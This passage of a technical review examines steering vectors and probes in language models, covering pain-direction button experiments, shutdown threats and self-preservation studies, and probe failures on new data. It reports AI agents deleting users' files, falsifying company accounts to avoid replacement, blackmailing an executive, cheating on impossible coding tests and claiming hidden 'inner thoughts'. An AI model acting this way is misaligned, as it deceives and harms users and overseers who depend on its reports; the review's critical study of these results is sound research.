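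They compared each direction with its opposite and with no steering, but list no random direction among the conditions. A random direction is unlikely to raise hostility to 4.44 while leaving the text coherent. It could, however, account for some of the increases of 0.28 and 0.37 under the threat directions. The tests also treat several responses to the same encounter as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. (The paper describes ten responses to each of the 20 encounters, or 200 per condition, but lists 100 for hostility and 125 for each threat.)

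Steering did not reproduce the study's main behavioral result, which was that realistic threat raised the rate of hostile acts more than symbolic threat did. That result came from the simulated town, where the characters had the statements in their prompts. The regression coefficients there were 0.33 for realistic threat and 0.16 for symbolic threat. Under steering, symbolic threat had the larger effect.

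### Adding the pain direction

Tagliabue and colleagues steered all 25 of their models with the pain direction from the free version of their dataset. They used 50 neutral prompts, such as one about putting receipts in a drawer. Each prompt ended in "I feel:", and the model continued it for 120 tokens.

| Coefficient | Typical completion |
|---|---|
| −2 to −1 | Calm and relaxed, or concerned and alarmed |
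| 0 | Mixed, without distress |
| 0.5 | Trapped, suffocating, failing at tasks |
| 1 to 2 | Worthless, unloved, a failure |
| 3 | Mostly repetition or nonsense |

The order was the same in every model, although some collapsed at a coefficient of 1 and others only at 2 or 3. Every prompt ended in "I feel:", so the experiment shows which feelings the steered models name, but not how often they would bring up feelings without that ending.

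Steering with the direction from the rigid version gave very similar results in 23 of the 25 models. That direction favors words such as *burning* in the unembedding, but the steered models wrote mostly about being worthless, overwhelmed or lost, and hardly at all about bodies. The words a direction favors in the unembedding are therefore a poor guide to what a model writes when the direction is added at an earlier layer.

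### The button experiments

The same researchers then tested whether the pain direction changes decisions. They gave Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters a choice between two buttons with arbitrary names, such as "violet" and "yellow", and told them what each button did. Before the task, they fine-tuned the models on 1,684 examples to stop them from denying that they have internal states. The released 32B model had answered all eight questions about its state with a denial, and the released 72B model had pressed a button in only about one trial in ten. The fine-tuning examples didn't contain the words "button" or "pain", but the rates below may not hold for the released models.

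In the first version, one button relieved the model's pain but caused harm, such as deleting the user's files, and the other did nothing. The unsteered 32B and 72B models chose the harmful button in 0% to 4% of first choices. Steering along the pain direction raised this to 25% to 71%, and steering along random directions of the same length raised it to 15% to 42%. The 7B model is less informative because it chose the harmful button in 20% to 49% of trials without steering.

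Even when the button offered no relief, the steered models chose harmful deletions in 51% to 94% of trials, compared with 0% to 5% when unsteered. The steered 32B model chose to delete the user's photos more often when the button offered nothing (75%) than when it offered relief (55%). The table shows selected results, for the 32B model unless otherwise noted.

| Choice | No steering | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
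|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| The same choice, 72B model | 0% | 11% | 22% | 54% | 51% |
| Delete its own weights or do nothing | 5% | 21% | 9% | 58% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete its own weights or turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |
| Delete the user's photos or their spam | 0% | 19% | 16% | 61% | 94% |

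Fear is the closest of these directions to threat, and in the 32B model it led to harmful deletions no more often than random directions did. Sadness had a large effect when the alternative was doing nothing or deleting spam, but a much smaller one when it was turning on a lamp. In the 72B model, sadness and pain had about the same effect on the one choice in the table, so the evidence that pain is special comes mainly from the 32B model.

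A later check with 100 more random directions supports the result for deletions that came with no promise of relief. On four such choices, the typical random direction led to harm in 5% to 21% of trials, and at most five of the 100 matched the pain direction on any one choice. The difference was less clear for buttons that also came with a promise of relief. The pain direction led to harm in 44% of trials and the median random direction in 22%, but 22 of the 100 random directions led to harm at least as often as the pain direction.

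The steered model does not seem to prefer harm. When asked which button would be "better" to press and which "worse", the steered 32B model named the harmful button for both on 52% of prompts. It never called the harmful button better and the harmless one worse. It also chose relief less often when offered free relief or nothing, in 56% of trials compared with 86% without steering and 81% when steered with random directions.

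General confusion does not explain the 32B model's choices either. When steered with the pain direction, it answered 69% of factual questions correctly, compared with 68.5% unsteered, and 99.6% of simple two-option questions. Steering reduced the 72B model's accuracy on the simple questions from 100% to 76.5%, so confusion may explain part of its behavior.

The effect holds only within a narrow range of steering strengths. At half the usual coefficient, the 32B model behaved almost as if unsteered. At 1.5 times the usual coefficient, it chose the button that deleted the photos over the one that did nothing in 40% of trials when the delete button came first and in 71% when it came second. Button order also mattered at the usual coefficient. The model chose the delete button in 95% of trials when it came first, and the overall rate of 75% implies about 55% when it came second.

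Text that activates the pain direction did not have the same effect as steering. The unsteered 32B model made 560 first choices across 140 conversations in which a user insulted, dismissed or gaslighted it, and it never chose to delete the photos. Deleting the photos is an extreme option, and a milder one might have produced a difference.

### Removing a direction

Subtracting a direction shifts the activation by a fixed amount, while ablating it sets the activation's component along that direction to zero. For the activation (3, 4) and the direction (1, 0), subtracting 5 times the direction gives (−2, 4), and ablation gives (0, 4). A score of zero does not necessarily mean the concept is absent. If ordinary harmless text scores 2 on a threat direction, ablation gives the activation a lower threat score than ordinary text has.

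Tagliabue and colleagues ablated the pain direction by changing the models' weights. They took every matrix M that writes to the residual stream and removed its output along v, where v has length one:

M′ = M − v (vᵀ M)

Ablating the pain direction reduced the projection onto it to zero at every layer. The fear and negative-emotion directions were also ablated, alone and with the pain direction, and a random direction was ablated for comparison. The ablated models' replies to 100 hostile conversations were then compared with those of the intact models.

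In 24 of 25 models, the replies stayed essentially the same. The exception was Gemma 2 2B Instruct, the smallest model trained to follow instructions. With both versions of the pain direction removed, it treated hostility as a joke in 26 of 100 replies, for instance answering an insult with "That's a good one!" It never did this when intact, or when the fear direction or the random direction was removed instead.

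The null result is hard to interpret because the intact models showed no distress that ablation could have removed. They mostly agreed with the user or said that AI has no feelings. A better test for threat would be to check whether ablation stops something a model reliably does in response to danger, such as warning a user about a gas leak.

### Whether the best detector also steers best

Bajwa and Poesio tested the same directions for detection and for steering in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their main measure of steering is how much it changes the model's judgment of a transcript. For deception, the model reads an honest dialogue and answers whether the assistant was deceptive. D is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", and the researchers steer only the tokens of the dialogue:

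effect = (D steered − D honest) / (D deceptive − D honest)

If D is −0.8 for honest dialogues, 0.4 for deceptive ones and −0.2 for steered honest ones, steering raises D by 0.6. The difference between honest and deceptive dialogues is 1.2, so the effect is 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5. An effect of 1 means steering changes the judgment as much as real deception would.

The table gives results on texts unlike the training data, with steering at two units.

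| Behavior | Best detector | AUROC | Best for steering | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception in role-play | Logistic regression, all tokens | 0.706 | Difference of means | 0.35 |
| High stakes | Logistic regression, all tokens | 0.774 | Difference of means | 1.34 |
| Sycophancy | Difference of means, last token | 0.879 | Attention probe | 0.77 |

The best detector was not the best direction for steering, except in one test. For high stakes, the logistic regression direction had a steering effect of only 0.32. For deception, its effect on dialogues like those in training was 0.13, compared with 1.53 for the difference of means. The exception was a second deception test, with 54 examples, where the difference of means over all tokens was best at both detection and steering. Its AUROC was 0.992, but its steering effect was only 0.05.

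The earlier example with threat and excitement shows how a good detector can be a poor direction for steering. There, threat adds (2, 0) to an activation, excitement adds (3, 3), and logistic regression finds (1, −1):

(1, −1) = (2, 0) − ⅓ (3, 3)

Adding the detecting direction thus adds threat and removes some excitement. This combination helps distinguish threats from exciting controls, but it means that steering with the direction does not change threat alone.

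The result for sycophancy is less certain than the other two. Bajwa and Poesio steered with a difference of means averaged over all tokens rather than the last-token direction that detected sycophancy best, although the sycophantic and candid replies differed mainly in the final answer. They also used the difference of means to choose the layers for every direction, which slightly favors that method.

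A high-stakes direction can change how a model classifies a conversation without much effect on what it writes. In a second measure, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the steered model's writing from 1 to 10 for the behavior and for coherence. The difference-of-means direction for high stakes, which had a large effect on judgments, raised the behavior rating on unfamiliar conversations only from 1.67 to 2.38. For deception, no direction changed the behavior rating by more than 1.4 points.

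For sycophancy, the two measures gave conflicting results. One unit of the difference of means raised the rating on new arithmetic questions from about 1 to 9.42, but its effect on the model's judgments was −0.92. Judged by the rating, the difference of means had the strongest effect on sycophancy, but the text was of poor quality, with coherence falling from 9.21 at half a unit to 4.17 at one unit.

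### Variation between inputs and wordings

Braun, in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, points out that steering that works on average can have no effect on some inputs and the opposite effect on others. He found that steering was more reliable when the activation differences of the individual training pairs pointed in similar directions, and also when the positive and negative examples were well separated.

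*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* tested this on six models and 38 datasets. Its best predictor compares the length of the difference of means with the variance within the two groups:

signal-to-noise ratio = |v|² / (S⁺ + S⁻)

This ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with the effect of steering, so it accounts for more than half of the variation in that effect. *What Can We Actually Steer?*, however, found no link between separation and steering success across 50 behaviors. The results may differ because the first study measured changes in multiple-choice answer scores, while the second rated free text. A clear separation between threats and controls is encouraging but does not guarantee that steering will work.

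Small changes to a question can weaken steering. In *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, Le and Le (2026) searched for synonym substitutions and typos that made steering fail. They tested four ways of computing the direction in five models. The share of questions on which steering pushed the answer in the intended direction dropped by up to 64%. When they reworded the training questions, the layer that an automatic method picked as best moved by up to 17 positions. Ordinary rewording should do less harm, because they looked for the most damaging changes. Some substitutions may also have changed a question's meaning despite passing a similarity check.

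The effect of steering can also depend on how the answers are encoded. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) measured steering effects relative to random directions and found a standardized effect of 4.94 with the original answer encoding but 0.00 when the encoding was reversed. This could happen if a direction pushes the model both toward the meaning of an answer and toward the label that stood for it in the training examples. The two effects would add in the original encoding and cancel in the reversed one.

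### Costs to other abilities

Raj asked how strongly one can steer a model before it gets worse at other things. He tested seven behaviors, including a "survival instinct", in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each behavior, he chose the steering strength that had the largest effect while keeping the loss on three general tests within a limit, and then checked the result on new questions. Random directions of the same length had almost no effect on the behaviors.

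| Allowed loss of accuracy | Settings with any steering | Settings that passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 percentage points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 percentage points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

To pass, a setting had to change the behavior and keep the loss of ability on three tests within the limit. At the strictest limit, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behavior, so most failures were due to lost ability. Settings that stayed within the limit on the three tests could still reduce other abilities. At the 3-point limit, accuracy on mathematical word problems fell by an average of 10.2 points, although the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 settings.

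Steering that worked on multiple-choice questions did not always work on free text. Steering moved sycophancy in both directions as intended, but the average hallucination rating rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether Raj added or subtracted the direction.

Steering also lowers the quality of free text. In *What Can We Actually Steer?*, coherence averaged 49.3 under steering and about 88 when the researchers prompted for the behavior instead. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that coherence broke down sooner when steering induced an extreme trait than when it pushed the model toward neutral responses. Losses on tests of knowledge and fluency did not predict the breakdown. When Choi and Weber steered a model along an axis between joy and anger, the text stayed fluent toward joy but turned into garbled profanity toward anger. Threat studies usually induce a negative state, so their text may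 become incoherent at fairly low steering strengths.

A model sometimes recovers while it is still being steered. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five models toward irrelevant topics as they answered practical questions. When asked how to calculate probabilities, Llama 3.3 70B began by discussing body positions, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to the question. It corrected itself successfully in 3.8% of responses, while the smaller models did so in less than 1%. The model seems to react largely to the text already written, because it corrected itself more often when the researchers gave it an off-topic beginning and did not steer it. A steering effect can thus change in strength within a single answer, and a rating of the whole answer would not show this.

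## Threats to the model itself: shutdown and self-preservation

Most of the texts that researchers use to extract threat directions describe dangers to people. In a shutdown threat, the target can be the model processing the text. Whether models represent such threats differently from threats to others is an open question. Researchers have compared activations in the two cases and studied scenarios in which an AI agent can cheat, falsify records or blackmail somebody to stay in operation.

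### Shutdown threats and suffering users

Tagliabue and colleagues wrote 420 short conversations, 20 in each of 21 categories. In 11 categories, the user mistreats or pressures the model, for example by insulting it, repeatedly rejecting its work or threatening to shut it down. In five, the user is suffering from physical pain, grief, abuse, a psychological crisis or the shock of witnessing harm. The other five are ordinary exchanges such as casual chat. The researchers read the activation at the last token before the reply. They expressed each score in standard deviations from the model's average over all the conversations. For pain, they averaged the scores from the rigid and free versions of the pain direction.

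| Conversations | Pain | Fear |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown threats | 0.23 | 0.70 |
| All harm aimed at the model | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| User suffering | −0.60 | 0.38 |
| Ordinary exchanges | −0.35 | −0.74 |

Harm aimed at the model scored higher than user suffering on the pain direction in all 25 models, and the researchers' wording controls do not fully explain the gap. User suffering scored higher on the fear direction, so the high fear score for shutdown threats is not evidence that this direction is specific to threats to the model.

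The fear direction may not be specific to threats either. In a revised version of the conversations, insults scored 0.59 on fear, not far below the shutdown threats in the original version, although an insult contains no threat of future harm.

The dataset has no conversations in which a user expects future harm, such as losing their home next week. These would be the most useful comparison for shutdown threats, which also concern future harm rather than present suffering. If such conversations scored about as high on fear as shutdown threats do, that would suggest the fear direction responds to threats in much the same way whoever the target is.

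### The model or whoever speaks next

Gaslighting had the highest pain score of any category, at 0.85, but this doesn't establish that the pain direction represents something bad happening to the model. A direction for "the next speaker is being hurt" would produce the same scores as a direction for "I am being hurt", because the researchers read every score just before a reply. At that point, "the model" could mean the neural network, the assistant persona it learned in training, or a character the conversation assigns to it, and in a normal chat all three are the next speaker.

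Tagliabue and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by swapping the roles. After rewriting the harms that only made sense for an AI, they gave the assistant all the user's lines, including the insults and the descriptions of suffering, and read the activations where the user was about to reply. If the pain direction followed the assistant, its scores should have reversed, because the assistant was now suffering and the user was under attack, but they hardly changed.

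| Version of the conversations | Harm to the next speaker | Other speaker's suffering | Gap on pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.43 | −0.60 | 1.03 |
| Roles swapped | 0.46 | −0.52 | 0.98 |
| Next speaker has the model's own name | 0.57 | −0.72 | 1.29 |
| Next speaker is a talking teapot | 0.59 | −0.68 | 1.27 |
| Dialogue in a book the user is writing | 0.24 | −0.30 | 0.55 |

The swap makes it unlikely that the direction follows the assistant's place in the chat format. However, changing the speaker's name or role cannot separate the next speaker from the network, because the network predicts every speaker's words, including the user's.

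Giving the next speaker another identity made little difference. The researchers tried nine, including Marie Curie, a nurse and a masochist, and harm scored between 0.57 and 0.60 under all of them. But they introduced each identity with a single exchange, so the models may not have adopted it. When the researchers collected replies, 61% of those from base models cast as a teapot were garbled.

If the pain direction represented shutdown as harm to an AI in particular, a shutdown threat should score lower when the model is playing a nurse or a teapot. Shutdown threats and attempts to make the model break its rules did score lower relative to other harms, but only by 0.09 on average, compared with a gap of about 1 between harm and suffering. The scores fell in 16 of the 25 models.

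When the conversations were presented as dialogue in a book, so that the model was neither the target nor the next speaker, the gap on the pain direction fell by about half. Without rescaling the scores, it fell to 22% of its earlier size in the median model. The gap along a random direction fell to 14%, so much of the drop may come from the book framing making all the conversations more alike, rather than from the pain direction depending on who is about to speak. The random result is less stable, however, because that gap was small to begin with.

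The fear scores are more relevant to threat but harder to interpret. With the original chat format, the other speaker's suffering scored 0.21 above harm to the next speaker, and swapping the roles increased the difference to 0.33. With named characters, harm to the next speaker scored higher instead, by 0.05 to 0.25. Whether fear is higher for others than for the model therefore depends on how the researchers formatted the conversation.

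Choi and Weber mention a related finding. The study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 led by Sofroniew identified separate representations for the emotions of the person speaking and those of the other person in the conversation. A model could need this distinction to write any dialogue, whether or not it represents itself as a possible victim.

### Shutting down the model or another process

*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) makes a more direct comparison between the model's own shutdown and that of another process. Each scenario offers two answers, one accepting the shutdown and one keeping the process running, and the paper tests them in both orders. The model is small, with 0.8 billion parameters.

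A classifier using activations from three layers detected 75% of the held-out shutdown scenarios, and 90% of its detections were correct. It detected 34 of the 48 scenarios about shutting down the model and 38 of the 48 about shutting down another process. Davaripour trained it to treat both kinds as one class, so the result does not show whether the activations distinguish them. Training a probe to tell the two kinds apart would test this, provided that the scenarios differed only in what was being shut down.

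The steering direction comes from the model's answers rather than from a contrast set. Davaripour calculated how the difference between the scores of the two answers would change with a small change in the activation h, then averaged over 24 training scenarios:

v ∝ average gradient of (score for "keep running" − score for "stop") with respect to h

The preference for "keep running" increases fastest along this direction. The direction may not necessarily represent shutdown, danger or survival, since anything that favors that answer would contribute to it. Davaripour subtracted it at strengths from 0.01 to 0.20 times the length of the activation and kept the smallest change that reversed the answer without making other tokens much more likely.

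Steering made the model accept the shutdown in only 4 of the 123 cases in which the classifier had correctly detected a shutdown and the model preferred to keep the process running. All four concerned the model's own shutdown. If the successes had fallen on these cases at random, the chance of this would be about 3%, but the scenarios come in families and aren't independent. In all four, the model had already accepted the shutdown when it saw the answers in the other order. Steering therefore made the model's answers consistent in cases where the model had no firm preference.

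Without steering, among the held-out scenarios that the classifier detected, the model preferred to keep itself running in 33 of 68 presentations (49%) and to keep another process running in 51 of 76 (67%). Because the model chose "keep running" more often when something else was at risk, that answer is weak evidence of self-preservation in this model. The two sets of scenarios may differ in other ways, so the 18-point gap is not a clean measure of how the model treats itself and others.

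### The self-preservation vector

*Survive at All Costs* studies larger models under "survival pressure". Its benchmark has 1,000 scenarios in which an AI agent faces a crisis, such as a superior competitor or the bankruptcy of the company that runs it. The agent can make a safe choice, which is legal and ethical but may lead to its shutdown, or a risky one, which preserves it by harmful means such as deleting evidence of a privacy violation.

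The researchers computed a persona vector for self-preservation in Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using answers given under opposed instructions. They averaged the layer 20 activations over each answer and projected the average onto the vector. Risky answers had higher projections than safe ones in all three models. When each model made a single choice, a linear classifier using the projections separated risky from safe answers with an AUROC of 0.87 in Qwen, 0.78 in Llama and 0.81 in the DeepSeek model.

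These projections come from answers the models had already written. A risky answer usually explains why the agent should stay in operation, so the vector may detect this explanation rather than anything that led to the choice. The researchers also projected the last token of the prompt, before the model answers, but the increase they describe is in the answers. A higher projection at that token would be better evidence that the vector represents a disposition.

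Steering avoids this problem because the researchers change the activations while the model is answering. The table gives the share of risky choices at selected coefficients.

| Model | −2 | No steering | +2 | +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 8.8% | 29.2% | 21.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.7% | 7.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.6% | 7.5% | 8.1% | 9.0% |

The effect is large only in Qwen. If each figure comes from all 1,000 scenarios, the standard errors for the other two models are about 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, so their changes at +2 could easily be due to chance. A coefficient of 2 may also be a weaker intervention in one model than in another. In Qwen, the rate fell between +3 and +4, probably because over 60% of its outputs at +4 were endless repetition. The paper lists no random direction for comparison.

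Even the result for Qwen does not isolate self-preservation. In every scenario, the choice that saves the agent is also unethical. The instructions for writing the scenarios required this, and also specified that the risky choice be unlikely to be detected and that its bad consequences go unmentioned. A direction for dishonesty or for ignoring rules might therefore raise the rate just as much. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could add scenarios in which the agent can save itself harmlessly, and others in which breaking the law benefits only someone else.

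Changing the prompt had a larger effect than steering. The researchers added a statement that fulfilling the mission was most important and that the agent would be useless after a shutdown. This raised the rate of risky choices from 8.2% to 46.4% in Qwen, from 4.1% to 9.9% in Llama and from 6.3% to 14.1% in the DeepSeek model. The statement stresses the mission as much as survival, so the emphasis on the mission may explain the increase.

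### "Inner thoughts" as an invitation to role-play

The benchmark's highest rates of risky choices come from a different prompt, in which the researchers ask the model for "superficial thoughts" to show to users and "true inner thoughts that will not be known by anyone", with a separate choice for each. They asked three models for only one choice, and the last column of the table shows those rates.

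| Model | Risky "superficial" choice | Risky "inner" choice | Risky single choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.9% | 92.7% | |
| Grok-4 | 2.7% | 68.2% | |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 16.3% | 45.9% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.1% | 25.8% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14.1% | 14.0% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 25.3% | 1.3% | |

The researchers conclude that models prone to risky choices often conceal them. But a prompt that calls one set of thoughts superficial and another true strongly encourages a model to play a character with a secret. GPT-5-Chat may have done just that, and the figures for several other models fit this explanation better than they fit concealment.

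Llama made the risky choice in 4.1% of scenarios when it gave a single answer. In the two-thought format, even the answer meant for users was risky in 16.3%. The format raised the rate of risky choices in both answers, for Llama and for the other two models with a single-choice result. This suggests that the format did more than uncover a hidden preference, because uncovering one should have left the answer meant for users about as safe as before.

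Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking's public choices were risky in 25.3% of scenarios and its secret choices in 1.3%, the reverse of the expected pattern. Deception is an unlikely explanation, because a deceptive model would have little reason to appear worse than it is. The result could easily occur if the model interpreted the prompt as a request for two contrasting thoughts.

The researchers also examined the reasoning that some models write before answering. When Grok-4's inner thought was risky, its reasoning favored the risky choice only 44% of the time. They take this as a sign that written reasoning can fail to reveal an inner thought, but the "inner thought" could equally be just more text produced on request. They acknowledge that there is no agreed way to find out what models really think, and that their prompt tends to make responses malicious.

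They removed the specific actions from the choices in one test and removed the choices altogether in another. Rates of harmful behavior remained high, at 70% to 94% in the five models given the open-ended version. But both variants kept the request for superficial and inner thoughts, so neither tests whether that request causes the harmful behavior.

Their experiment with a financial agent is stronger evidence because it did not prompt the models for inner thoughts. Four models prepared five years of a company's accounts after a prompt told them that the board would replace them if losses continued. None falsified the reports in the two profitable years. In the last of the three loss-making years, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM-4.5 each reported a false profit in four of five runs, and Qwen3-235B did so in two.

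The initial prompt still contains a strong hint, a note marked as secret that tells the agent nobody will monitor what it does to the raw data. The researchers then added that unfair conduct would also lead to dismissal. GLM-4.5 stopped falsifying reports, but Gemini falsified them in all five runs, DeepSeek in four and Qwen in one. Either these models expected to escape detection, or they were responding to something other than the risk of dismissal, such as the suggestion that a good agent reports a profit.

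### Whether stated self-preservation drives blackmail

Models sometimes explain harmful choices by saying that they want to survive. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested whether such statements affect the choice. They used Lynch and colleagues' scenario, in which an AI agent facing replacement can blackmail an executive over his affair. For each of four reasoning models, they collected 20 chains of reasoning that ended in blackmail.

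Deleting one sentence from a chain is not enough, because the model may make the same point again a few lines later. The researchers therefore had the model rewrite the chain from the sentence onward, 100 times for each sentence. When the idea came back, they intervened again until it stayed away. They counted how many interventions this took and compared the outcomes of the chains with and without the idea:

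effect = Σ p(a) log (p(a) / q(a))

Here p(a) is the share of chains that end in outcome a once the idea is gone, and q(a) is the share when the sentence is present. The six outcomes range from explicit blackmail to accepting the replacement. The effect is zero if removing the idea doesn't change these shares.

Self-preservation statements, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", were the easiest kind to remove in all four models, and about one to four interventions kept them from reappearing. Their effect on the outcome was only about 0.001 to 0.003. If blackmail and no blackmail were the only outcomes, an effect of 0.003 would correspond to the blackmail rate falling from 50% to about 46%. Sentences that formulated a plan, such as emailing the executive about his affair, had larger effects.

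Macar and colleagues suggest that the models use self-preservation mainly to justify a decision they reach in another way. Their result depends on ensuring that a removed idea does not return later in the reasoning. Under a simpler measure that ignored later repetitions, all kinds of sentence had roughly equal effects. Inserting self-preservation sentences into the reasoning also had little effect.

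The experiment concerns what models write about survival, not how they respond to the threat. Even after the researchers removed every statement about survival, the prompt still included the threat of replacement, and the model could react to it without mentioning it. In *SurvAIval*, which varied the threat itself, agents blocked the outcome twice as often when they faced permanent deletion as when they faced restriction. A threat can therefore affect behavior even if sentences about it do not. Projecting the activations onto a self-preservation vector at each step of the reasoning would show whether the vector is active in chains that never mention survival.

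These findings are another reason to be cautious about the "inner thoughts" in *Survive at All Costs*. A model's statement that it acted to preserve itself is weak evidence of why it did so, especially when the model was prompted for a secret reason.

### A direction from Zen koans

*Disentangling Self-Preservation in Language Models* (ICML 2026) derived a steering direction from answers to Zen koans, the paradoxical stories and questions that Zen teachers give their students. The direction has no obvious connection to survival, but steering Gemma-3-27B-it along it lowered the rate of blackmail by 46 percentage points in a scenario where the model faced shutdown and replacement. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by 2.4 points.

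The study also found a representation associated with self-preservation that was separate from the koan direction, and concludes that steering reduced blackmail through something other than this representation. This agrees with the resampling results, in which self-preservation statements had little influence on blackmail. A drop in blackmail under steering therefore does not show that the steering vector represents self-preservation.

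It is less clear what the koan direction does represent. Answers to koans may differ from ordinary answers in detachment, acceptance, vagueness or literary style, and any of these could interfere with planning a threat. Steering might reduce blackmail by making the model more accepting of being replaced or by making it worse at agent tasks. MMLU does not test the second possibility. Testing the steered model on harmless agent tasks, such as sorting emails and arranging meetings, would help distinguish the two.

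The study also found that models' self-descriptions depend heavily on the prompt. An instruction about "presence" raised the rate at which leading models affirmed subjective experience from 0.8% to 43.2%. Claims of experience differ from claims about survival, but a change this large suggests that either could reflect the prompt more than the model.

### Calm, confidence and cheating

*Emotion steering moves cheat* (2026), a blog post, steered Gemma-2-2B along emotion directions under a shutdown threat. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against AI-written work. The model plays a coding assistant that has failed seven attempts at an impossible test and faces shutdown if it fails the eighth. It can admit failure or cheat. The author used steering vectors 15% as long as a typical activation, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each of about 50 responses per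 condition committed to cheating.

| Way to cheat | No steering | Calm added | Calm and confidence added | Calm and confidence subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark the solution as verified | 26% | 22% | 44% | 4% |
| Copy a stored answer | 46% | 13% | 8% | 0% |
| Report success to the checking service | 56% | 55% | 43% | Not reported |

The rise from 26% to 44% is weak evidence that a calm and confident model is more willing to cheat. With 50 responses in each condition, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0 to 36 points, and an earlier run with somewhat different prompts and vectors found 28% instead of 44%. Ratings from a second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, agreed only moderately with Sonnet's, with a kappa of 0.44, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. For this reason the author considers gaps below about 15 points unreliable, and this one is 18. The gap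 between adding and subtracting the combined direction, 44% against 4%, is much harder to explain by chance.

In the second task, adding the combined direction and subtracting it both made cheating much rarer. If the direction simply controlled the model's willingness to cheat, either adding or subtracting it should have made cheating more common. Steering may instead have disrupted the steps needed to find and copy the stored answer.

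The experiment also does not separate calm from confidence. The two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.88, so if they are equally long, their sum has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with each. Adding confidence to calm therefore hardly changes the steering direction, but it could nearly double the steering vector's length if the author did not rescale the sum. The difference between 22% with calm and 44% with both may come mainly from stronger steering or from chance.

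These results conflict with the Claude Sonnet 4.5 study less than they first appear to. Choi and Weber report that, in that study, adding a "desperate" direction increased blackmail and reward hacking (getting credit for a task without doing it as intended), while adding a "calm" direction reduced both. In Gemma, adding calm alone at the strength shown in the table left cheating about the same in two tasks and reduced it sharply in the third. Cheating rose only when calm was combined with confidence, and only in one task. The two studies also used very different models and scenarios, so even a clear disagreement would not show that either was wrong.

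All three tasks included the shutdown threat, so the experiment cannot show how much the threat contributed. Repeating the tasks without the threat would show whether calm changes the model's response to danger or only how it handles an impossible task.

The same post describes another direction, computed from stories about AI agents acting with and without authorization, that also affected cheating. In a version of the third task that presented the shortcut as authorized, subtracting this direction lowered the cheating rate from 65% to 20%, and adding it raised the rate to 72%. So whether the model treats a shortcut as permitted may affect cheating at least as much as how threatened the model is.

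The authorization direction was at right angles to the calm direction by construction, but steering along it also moved the activations of the resulting responses along the calm direction, by about half as much as along the authorization direction. Directions that are separate where a researcher adds one of them can still become linked as the model processes the change and writes its answer. The koan direction could likewise have affected self-preservation in Gemma-3-27B-it, even though the two were separate to begin with.

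## What a successful probe does and does not show

Many of the results so far rest on probes or projections that separate two groups of texts, often almost perfectly. Getting from there to the claim that a model represents threat takes several steps:

1. A probe can tell from a model's activations whether a new text describes a threat.
2. The probe responds to the threat itself, not to something that tends to accompany threats in these texts.
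3. The model has already worked out that the text is threatening, and the probe only reads the result.
4. The model uses this result when it produces a response.

A high AUROC on held-out texts supports only the claim that the probe can distinguish threatening from non-threatening texts using the model's activations. The probe may be detecting an unfriendly tone. A flexible probe may also combine "knife" and "door" into a danger signal that the model itself doesn't compute. Even if the model does compute one, its later layers may not use it. Evidence that they do is necessary if "represents" implies an effect on behavior, but not if it means only that the information is available.

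Availability alone is a weak claim, because a model computes its activations from the text and nothing else. For a text x, its activations h and a label y such as "threat", information theory gives

I(h; y) ≤ I(x; y)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The activations cannot contain more information about threat than the words do, and a powerful enough probe could work from the words directly. A probe's success is therefore informative only if the probe is too simple to do that work itself, which is the main reason for using linear ones.

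### New topics and formats

A probe that detects a feature only correlated with the target concept should fail on texts where that correlation does not hold. Marks and Tegmark tested their truth probes across datasets for this reason. More recent studies of probes for other concepts have found large failures.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Their accuracy was above 98% on held-out requests from the same datasets. On two other collections of harmful requests, the accuracy of one probe for Llama-3.1-70B fell from 99.4% to about 0.5%. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate on the original datasets, so the high initial accuracy required little understanding of harm.

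An accuracy near zero is strange, since guessing would give 50%. The new collections contained only harmful requests, and the probe classified almost all of them as harmless. Its cut-off may have been wrong for these texts. An AUROC, which does not depend on a cut-off, would show whether the probe still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones.

Their next experiment is harder to explain that way. GPT-4o turned harmful requests into harmless ones of the same form, such as by changing "bomb" to "bread" in a question about how to make one. The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions, but only 0% to 17% when GPT-4o also changed the phrasing. The probes had learned a form that was typical of harmful requests in the training data and absent from harmless ones.

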